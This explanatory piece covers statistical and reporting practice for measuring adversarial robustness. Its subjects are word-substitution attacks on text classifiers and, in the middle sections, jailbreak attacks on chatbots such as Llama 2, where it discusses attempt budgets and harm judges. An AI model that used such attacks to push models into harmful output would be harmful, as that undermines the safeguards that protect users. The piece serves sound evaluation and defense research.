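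The usual formula also breaks down on small samples. An attack that fails on all 100 texts gets an interval of zero width, as if the true success rate were certainly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

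(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the 95% Wilson interval for the attack success rate is 0% to 3.7%. If six succeed, the interval is 2.8% to 12.5%, while the usual normal approximation gives 1.3% to 10.7%.

Small samples also exaggerate the gaps that reach significance. With 100 texts per model, only gaps of about 14 points or more are significant, so if the true gap is 5 points, any significant result in the right direction will be roughly 2.8 times the true gap or more. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn of this effect in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* and show that even standard test sets can be too small. They estimated that with the 1,821 texts in the SST-2 test set, only improvements of about 1.0 point or more over the best model of the time could be reliably detected, but the average improvement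 claimed in the papers they surveyed was 0.57 points.

### Testing two models on the same texts

A comparison of two models is more precise if both are tested on the same texts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the gap, so the ten points are stronger evidence that the second student is better.

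McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as the standard test for two classifiers on the same data, uses only the texts on which the models differ. If b is the number of texts that only model A got right and c the number that only model B got right, then:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The table shows two invented cases in which A has 40% robust accuracy and B has 37% on the same 1,000 texts.

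| | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 340 | 185 |
| Only A right | 60 | 215 |
| Only B right | 30 | 185 |
| Both wrong | 570 | 415 |
| χ² | 900/90 = 10.0 | 900/400 = 2.25 |

The 3-point gap is significant in the first case but not in the second. The unpaired formula uses only the two percentages, so it gives the same margin of ±4.3 points in both cases. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing and 8 points with it. If researchers also average many answers per question, 2 to 4 points are enough.

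The paired test would find a significant difference between 38.6% and 37.9% only if the two defenses had different outcomes on no more than about ten of the 1,000 texts, which is unlikely for methods as different as data augmentation and RanMASK. Readers can't check this, because the test needs the outcome for every text and the benchmark's tables give only totals. When two papers drew different random samples from the same dataset, the paired test can't be used, but Miller notes that the unpaired test still works.

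### What repeated runs add

A defense that inserts random synonyms or hides random words can survive an attack in one run and fail in the next. Repeating the run reduces this source of noise but leaves the noise from the choice of texts. Adapting Miller's formula to a defense, with K runs on each of n texts:

variance of robust accuracy = (variance between texts + average variance within a text / K) / n

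Suppose the chance of surviving the attack is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across 1,000 texts. The margin of error is then ±3.1 points with one run, ±2.2 with four and at least ±1.8 however many runs the researchers add. Extra runs would narrow the margin even less for a defense whose outcome on a given text rarely changes.

*Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models* (2022) reports a randomized defense tested five times against each of seven attacks. For most attacks, the resulting accuracy did not differ significantly from the model's original accuracy in a t-test. This doesn't show that the defense fully restored accuracy, because five runs can miss a small loss. If all five runs used the same texts, the spread between them doesn't show how the defense would do on other texts.

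When a defense is randomized, the attack itself may need repetition too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises repeating each step of the attack and averaging the results, because a single response may mislead the search. It also recommends running the attack once with the randomness fixed. If the attack still fails, it is probably not working correctly, and the failure should not count in the defense's favor.

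An average over runs can understate the success of an attacker who is able to try again. If an altered text fools the model 10% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends that defenses avoid randomness whenever possible, in both deployment and evaluation.

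### Two conditions for a meaningful comparison

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a more general account of when attack success rates can be compared. They apply ideas from statistical inference and social science measurement theory to red teaming, which means testing an AI system by trying to make it misbehave. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is well defined only if researchers specify what counts as success, which population of requests the test represents, what resources the attacker has, and how the results of several tries are combined.

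A comparison of two published rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own probability. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a failure of coherence to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise but no more comparable.

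The same conditions apply to text classifiers. Comparing an attack run limited to 100 queries with one limited to 2,200 fails the coherence condition if the aim is to say which model is more robust. Counting altered reviews as successful attacks when their sentiment really changed fails the validity condition.

Their main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 chatbot, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the attack with the higher rate, the researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request, used a scoring model to pick one, and counted a success if a second model judged it harmful. The other attack got a single response per request. If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent responses is:

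1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%

We therefore can't tell from the 58-point gap which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that the comparison would be fairer if the other attack also had 392 attempts.

A further example concerns validity. Two chatbots each give a harmful response half the time, and an automated judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured success rate is:

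measured rate = share of harmful responses caught × true rate + share of harmless responses flagged × (1 − true rate)

Two chatbots that each give harmful responses half the time can have different measured rates if the judge's error rates differ between them. If the judge flags 76% of one chatbot's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. If it flags 90% of the other's harmful responses and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%, which makes the second chatbot look less safe than the first.

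Such faults often can't be corrected afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study. They exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behavior, since one example can reveal a weakness and no rate is needed.

### The same faults in tests of chatbots

In a chatbot test, the denominator is usually a set of harmful requests, the budget is the number of tries allowed for each, and a judge decides whether a response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model. A rate of 50% means half the requests produced at least one success, though successes could be a tiny share of all the responses.

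Tests of attacks on chatbots, more often than tests on classifiers, keep requests that would have succeeded without an attack. In one large study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, chatbots complied with between 31% and 52% of the unaltered requests. Many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Any attack's success rate on that set therefore includes requests that would have succeeded anyway, just as a classifier attack's success rate does when a paper counts texts the model already got wrong.

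Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (October 2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the budget and the judge affect attack success rates. They ran eight attack methods on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. On one model, method A led method B by 32 points, 64% to 32%. After they changed the number and arrangement of tries, B led A by 50 points, 66% to 16%. With 50 requests, chance in the choice of requests can explain gaps of up to about 19 points. Both gaps are well above that, so a significance test would not have revealed that the ranking depended on the number and arrangement of tries.

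Changing how success was judged had an even larger effect. One method succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and in 2.7% when a language model judged whether the response gave specific, convincing help. Many responses contained no refusal but only restated the request.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested requests with no attack. With one response per request, Llama 2 gave no successes by either standard. With 100 responses, the success rate was 100% by refusal phrases and 50% by the language model judge. An attack that gets many tries therefore needs a baseline of unaltered requests with the same number of tries.

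Published rates may also come from an attack's most successful settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting how far the best rate exceeds the average over all tested settings, and the share of requests that succeeded under at least one setting.

Papers often rely on the judge to determine what counts as success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or used whatever the judge model had learned to flag.

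Wan and colleagues then applied eight judges from these papers to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the chatbot. A person who labeled all the responses found rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, too close to tell apart. But one automated judge gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, and another gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the second gap was still significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and it arose largely because that judge flagged refusals for mentioning bombs or weapons.

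### When a rough comparison is good enough

Demanding a perfect match would rule out nearly every comparison between papers, and some gaps are too large for a mismatch to explain. Wan and colleagues also compared two attacks with very different success rates. The same attack scored higher under all eight judges, by 58 to 91 points, so a reader can trust the order without knowing which judge is best, although the size of the gap remains uncertain. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that requiring a judge to return ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points but did not change the ranking of the attacks.

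How large a gap between two published figures must be to suggest a real difference depends on how the evaluations differ. For word substitution attacks, raising the query limit from 100 to 300 added about 40 points to TextFooler's success rate on AG News, and switching from averaged scores to votes added about 47 points to SAFER's robust accuracy. If two papers differ in either respect, that alone may explain a 30-point gap between their figures. The same gap would be convincing if the papers differed only in which 1,000 texts they randomly sampled.

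If the settings match and the gap is larger than chance would explain, the reader can conclude that one model was more robust to that attack, on that dataset and under those limits. A broader claim needs more evidence, because the ranking can change with the attack. In the benchmark's AG News results, FreeLB++ was 13.6 points ahead of RanMASK under TextFooler but 7.7 points behind it under BERT-Attack, and chance would not explain either gap.

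If the settings differ, the reader can still accept the order of the two models when the difference favors the model with the worse result, or is known to matter much less than the gap between the figures. Even then, the reader can't rely on the exact size of the gap. If neither condition holds, the reader can quote both figures with their settings but can't say which model is more robust.

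## Writing up the result: the conventions that benchmarks proposed and whether papers follow them

Three papers from 2020 and 2021 proposed ways to standardize robustness tests for text classifiers. Li and colleagues compared defenses, Morris and colleagues compared complete attacks, and Yoo and colleagues compared the search methods inside attacks.

| | Li and colleagues (TextDefender) | Morris and colleagues | Yoo and colleagues |
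|---|---|---|---|
| Set beforehand | Perturbation cap, candidate set, sentence similarity threshold, query budget | Limits on meaning, grammar, character overlap and suspicion, as the use requires | Source of replacements and all limits on them |
| Vary | The defense | The search method or the limits, never both at once | The search method, at many query budgets |
| Report | Clean accuracy, robust accuracy, success rate, queries | Success rate, plus a check that altered texts meet each limit | Success rate, queries, share of words changed, sentence similarity, change in perplexity |
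| Texts attacked | 1,000 per dataset | 1,000 per dataset | 1,000 per dataset, or 500 for short film reviews |

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text, so a large increase suggests that the attack has produced unnatural wording.

Li and colleagues give numerical limits that other researchers can copy. Morris and colleagues name four kinds of limit but leave the choice to the evaluator, because attackers have different needs. For example, someone trying to get a plagiarized essay past a checker needs correct grammar, while someone distributing an illegal PDF may not care whether readers notice the changes, since the readers want the document anyway.

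They also say how to test whether altered texts meet the limits. To test meaning, they ask people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved it, and require an average of at least 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. They object to the more common question of how "similar" two texts are, because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ. To test suspicion, they show people a mixture of real and altered texts and ask which are which. On short film reviews, people guessed correctly 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with the tightened attack, where guessing at random would give 50%.

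The recommendations conflict on how similar an altered text must be to the original. Li and colleagues adopted TextFooler's sentence threshold of 0.84, although Morris and colleagues had already found TextFooler's settings too loose to preserve meaning. The benchmark's list of four limits also has no similarity threshold for individual words, which was the limit that mattered most when Morris and colleagues removed limits one at a time. A paper can therefore follow the TextDefender conventions and still count as successful attacks many altered texts that Morris and colleagues would reject.

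### What the toolkits set and print by default

Many researchers run attacks from a software library, so the library's defaults can affect results as much as a benchmark's advice. Morris and colleagues, in the paper that introduced TextAttack, describe every attack as a combination of four parts:

- The goal function decides what counts as success, such as any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer.
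- The constraints are the limits an altered text must meet.
- The transformation supplies the possible changes, such as synonyms or misspellings.
- The search method chooses among them.

A paper that specifies all four parts, with their values, has described most of what another researcher needs to repeat the attack. Often a paper gives only the name of a "recipe", a ready-made combination modeled on an earlier publication. The recipes have very different limits. These are three of them, with the settings printed in 2020:

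| Recipe | Perturbation cap | Candidates per word | Sentence similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 20% | 8 | None; uses word distance and a language model |
| BAE | None | 50 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 40% | 48 | 0.2 |

BAE and BERT-Attack measure similarity with the same encoder and on the same scale, so BAE's threshold of 0.94 is stricter than BERT-Attack's 0.2. The comparison is inexact because BAE compares 15 words at a time and BERT-Attack compares the whole text. None of the three printed recipes includes a query budget. A paper that says only that it ran BERT-Attack from TextAttack may have allowed changes to 40% of the words, while Li and colleagues allowed 30% on news and 10% on IMDB. Because of such differences, TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing recipes directly.

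Even an attack with the same name and similar limits can give different results in different software. Morris and colleagues compared TextAttack's success rates with those in the original papers:

| Attack and victim model | Dataset | Original paper | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack, LSTM | IMDB | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| BAE, LSTM | IMDB | 73.2% | 88.8% |
| TextFooler, BERT | IMDB | 85.0% | 100.0% |
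| TextFooler, BERT | AG News | 86.7% | 79.5% |

They explain the first two differences. Their genetic attack was a faster version with stricter language checks, which also cut the share of changed words from 14.7% to 4.0%. Their LSTM was trained on different word vectors from the LSTM in the BAE paper, which made it easier to fool with synonyms. They give no reason for the TextFooler differences, which go in opposite directions on the two datasets. The TextAttack figures for IMDB come from only 100 reviews, because some attacks needed more than four days for 1,000, but chance alone would not explain the difference between 85% and 100%. A paper should therefore name the software and its version as well as the attack.

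The libraries also differ in what they count. While an attack runs, TextAttack prints a tally of texts that succeeded, failed or were skipped, with the total. Those counts are enough to calculate clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate. OpenAttack, another library, prints the number of attacked texts, the number of successes and a success rate:

attack success rate = successful instances / total attacked instances

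This formula has no separate term for skipped texts, so it matches the usual definition only if the texts that the model already misclassifies have been removed beforehand.

Islam, Serra and Jajodia (2024) ran all the attacks in *GenFighter* with OpenAttack. Their success rate excludes skipped texts, as the check used for the TextDefender tables shows. For undefended RoBERTa on IMDB under the PWWS attack, the success rate of 84.6% and the robust accuracy of 14.4% add up to 99.0%. If the success rate included skipped texts in its denominator, the sum would be close to the model's clean accuracy, which is about 94% on the full test set.

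Papers also need to say which texts each average covers. OpenAttack keeps a separate count for each additional measure and skips texts for which that measure has no value, so two averages from one run may cover different texts. TextAttack's documentation, for example, gives the average number of queries and changed words "among the 157 successful attacks" in its run on 200 film reviews. But 157 was the number of attempted attacks, and only 128 succeeded, so a reader can't tell from the sentence which group the averages cover.

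Papers may also need to define what counts as a query. TextAttack stores the model's outputs and reuses them when a search returns to the same text, which made the genetic attack five times as fast. When a search revisits texts this often, the query count depends heavily on whether it includes reused outputs.

Papers often use the same name for two different accuracies, which causes some confusion. The *Glossary* in the documentation for HEART, a robustness toolkit, gives them separate names. "Robust accuracy" covers all samples, while "adversarial accuracy" covers only those the model classified correctly before the attack. In the invented run of 1,000 texts, these would be 36% and 40%.

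The term "black-box" is also ambiguous. TextAttack labels BERT-Attack a black-box attack because it does not look inside the model. Formento and colleagues reserve the term for attacks that use no information from the victim's system, and call an attack "gray-box" if it uses the model's scores or labels. By their definition, BERT-Attack is a gray-box attack. Writing "the attack had access to the confidence score for every category" is safer than using either term.

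### Live attacks or a fixed set of altered texts

All three standardization papers use live attacks, which search for new altered texts against each model. The alternative is to create the altered texts once and give the same ones to every model.

A fixed set of adversarial texts makes results repeatable. Two laboratories that use it don't have to match their search methods, caps or software versions, and they can compare models text by text, which makes small differences easier to detect. People also need to check the labels only once. The drawback is that the texts were made to fool whatever model the creators attacked, which may be years old, and nobody has searched for the weaknesses of the model being tested. A fixed set also gives no query count, because testing involves no search.

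*GenFighter* happens to contain both kinds of test. Its defense rewrites unusual-looking texts until they resemble the training data, and then combines the model's predictions for several versions. Islam and colleagues compared it with two other defenses. Flooding-X stops training from reducing the model's error on the training texts too far, and RMLM adds random noise to a text and then corrects it. They attacked each model directly, and also tested each one on texts altered to fool the undefended model. These are the accuracies on AG News, with RoBERTa as the base model:

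| Defense | TextFooler, live | TextFooler, fixed texts | BERT-Attack, live | BERT-Attack, fixed texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 49.6% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Flooding-X | 49.5% | 66.8% | 58.9% | 63.8% |
| RMLM | 76.3% | 83.8% | 44.4% | 70.7% |
| GenFighter | 79.7% | 87.4% | 65.8% | 75.9% |

Testing a defense on fixed adversarial texts and testing it under a live attack can lead to opposite conclusions. RMLM is 12.4 points better than no defense on BERT-Attack's fixed texts but 13.9 points worse under a live attack. Flooding-X gains 17.2 points on TextFooler's fixed texts and nothing under a live attack. Reporting only the fixed results would overstate both defenses' robustness to an attacker who adapts.

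The undefended model is also at a disadvantage in the fixed test, because the attack kept searching until that model gave a wrong answer. Almost any other model would do better on the resulting texts, even one with no defense. A fairer baseline would be a second undefended model, trained separately and not used to create the texts. The table of fixed results in *GenFighter* has no such baseline, so readers can't tell how much of each gain comes from the defense and how much from using a different model.

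A live attack is not always the harder test. On short film reviews from SST-2, RMLM had 58.7% accuracy under a live TextFooler attack and 55.8% on the fixed texts. GenFighter had nearly equal accuracy on the two tests, with 60.9% live and 61.3% fixed. As in the transfer tests by Raina and colleagues, these defenses may have misled the live search, perhaps through their randomness, though RMLM's 2.9-point gap could also be chance.

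Fixed sets can also be very large. *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2022) describes one with 1.5 million altered texts, produced by running twelve attacks on three classifiers trained on six datasets. It is mainly for training and testing programs that recognize which attack altered a text, rather than for ranking defenses. *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark for the same tasks, is meant to age more slowly. It automates the generation of texts so that researchers can add new attacks and better classifiers. But each extension creates a new test, so papers would have to say which version they used.

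### Whether papers follow the conventions

*SemRoDe* and *GenFighter*, both from 2024, are useful to check because they explicitly draw on earlier evaluation practice. In *SemRoDe*, Formento and colleagues say they follow TextDefender's settings. In *GenFighter*, Islam and colleagues report the same four measures as TextDefender.

| Entry | *SemRoDe* | *GenFighter* |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator of the success rate | All texts minus skipped ones | "Total attempted texts" |
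| Clean accuracy | Reported, for the attacked texts | Reported, for the full test set |
| Texts attacked | 500, judging by the figures | 1,000 |
| Perturbation cap | 30% | Not stated |
| Candidate set | 50 per word | Not stated |
| Sentence similarity threshold | 0.84 | Not stated |
| Query budget | 50 × number of words | Not stated |
| Average queries | Left out of the main tables | Reported |
| What the attacker sees | Scores or labels | Scores |

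The sample size for *SemRoDe* appears to be 500 texts, because every accuracy in its main table is a multiple of 0.2%. The margin of error for a rate near 50% would then be 4.4 points, compared with 3.1 points for a sample of 1,000 texts.

*GenFighter* adopted the TextDefender benchmark's measures but didn't state the attack limits. It reported 46.7% robust accuracy for undefended BERT on AG News under TextFooler, compared with 19.1% in the benchmark, although both papers used BERT-base, 1,000 random texts and the same column names. FreeLB++ also raised robust accuracy by only 11.5 points in *GenFighter*, compared with 32.4 points in the benchmark. Without the attack limits, a reader can't tell how much of these differences comes from the attack and how much from the trained models.

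*SemRoDe* states the limits on the attacks, but Formento and colleagues leave queries, changed words and similarity out of their tables because these "maintain constancy". Only the limits are constant. An attack that may change up to 30% of the words can still change more of them against one defense than against another.

They also deliberately depart from TextDefender by testing defenses against attacks used in training, arguing that models should be able to resist attacks that already exist. To see whether the benefit extends to other attacks, they trained a version of BERT on the output of each of four attacks and tested every version against all four. Under TextFooler, the version trained on TextFooler's own texts kept 39.0% accuracy on short film reviews, and the other three kept between 38.2% and 40.0%. Training on the same attack brought no visible advantage here, which a single result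 with matching attacks would not have shown.

*SemRoDe* measures all its rates on the same texts, so a reader can also find errors in them. The main table reports 85.8% clean accuracy, 39.0% robust accuracy and a 54.55% success rate for the version trained on TextFooler's texts, which are consistent. A second table repeats the two accuracies but gives the success rate as 56.97%, which can't be right.

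Neither set of conventions covers how researchers tune the defenses they compare against. Islam and colleagues ran other people's defenses with the settings in the published code. With RoBERTa on AG News, FreeLB++ then had a clean accuracy of 33.4% and a robust accuracy of 0.4% under PWWS. The low clean accuracy showed that training had failed, so they left those results out of their comparison. If they had reported only robust accuracy, the defense itself would have looked useless. In *SemRoDe*, FreeLB++ with RoBERTa had a normal clean accuracy of 91.6% on film reviews, so the training settings probably caused the failure, not the method or base model. Formento and colleagues describe how they changed the settings of two other defenses, InfoBERT and DSRM, after the original ones worked poorly.

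The size of a gain can be unclear even when a paper reports every accuracy. Islam and colleagues write that adding a paraphrasing step improved average robust accuracy by an "absolute" 12.7%. Their table shows that the average rose from 42.9% to 48.4%, which is an absolute increase of 5.4 points before rounding and a relative increase of 12.7%.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 also vary in whether they follow the conventions. Wang and Lin kept TextDefender's four measures, and three attack papers from 2026 state their query budgets. But Bouri and colleagues left skipped texts out when they calculated accuracy under attack. These examples are too few to show how common each practice is.

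### A filled-in reporting form

The form below applies these conventions to the invented run of 1,000 texts. The outcome counts are the same as before, and the settings and the figures for queries, changed words and label checks are illustrative.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Victim model | BERT-base, trained on film reviews, no defense |
| Texts | 1,000 drawn at random from the test set, with their identifiers published |
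| Outcomes | 100 skipped, 540 succeeded, 360 failed |
| Clean accuracy on these texts | 90.0% (95% interval 88.1% to 91.9%) |
| Robust accuracy over all texts | 36.0% (33.0% to 39.0%) |
| Attack success rate, skipped texts excluded | 60.0% (56.8% to 63.2%) |
| Goal of the attack | Any wrong answer |
| Search method | Greedy, with words ranked by deletion |
| Candidate set | 50 nearest words in a named table of word vectors |
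| Similarity thresholds | 0.9 for words and 0.84 for sentences, compared with the original text, encoder named |
| Perturbation cap | 10% of the words |
| Perturbation rate | 6% on average, over the 540 successes |
| Query budget | 50 × number of words |
| Average queries | 200 for successes, 600 for failures, 360 for all 900 attacks |
| What the attacker sees | Confidence scores for both categories, from a single prediction |
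| What the defender knew | Nothing about the attack or its synonyms |
| Label check | Three readers judged 100 random successes; 85 kept their label, so the valid success rate is about 51% |
| Detector | None, so there is no false-alarm rate |
| Software | Library and version, with every changed default |

A paper comparing several defenses would need one column for each and a row for how the researchers tuned them. An abstract has no room for the whole form, but one sentence can include the most important settings: "Robust accuracy was 36% on 1,000 film reviews under TextFooler, with at most 10% of the words changed and at most 50 queries per word."

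The main sources largely agree that robust accuracy covers all tested texts and that the usual success rate leaves out texts the model got wrong before the attack, even where a paper's wording is vague. They also agree that the same limits must apply to everything being compared, and that the number of queries matters.

Li and colleagues measure clean accuracy on the full test set, while TextAttack reports it for the texts selected for attack.

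Papers don't agree on a similarity threshold either. Li and colleagues use 0.84 for sentences. Morris and colleagues use 0.98 for sentences, with a different encoder, and add a threshold of 0.9 for words and a grammar check. The 0.84 in the form is an example, not a recommendation. Morris and colleagues also want people to judge the altered texts, but TextDefender's measures don't require human judgement.

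Benchmarks also disagree on query budgets. Li and colleagues set one budget based on the text's length, while Yoo and colleagues report results without a limit and at every budget up to 20,000 queries on Yelp reviews and 3,000 on shorter texts. Yoo and colleagues also report the share of changed words, which is not among TextDefender's four measures. Li and colleagues want the defender to have no access to the attacker's synonym list, but Formento and colleagues consider tests with a known attack useful too.

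Authors don't have to settle all these disputes before publishing. They can release a file that lists the original text, altered text, outcome, number of changed words and number of queries for each attack. Other researchers can then recalculate the rates with a different denominator, recheck the labels and, for a greedy attack like the one in the form, work out the results under tighter limits.
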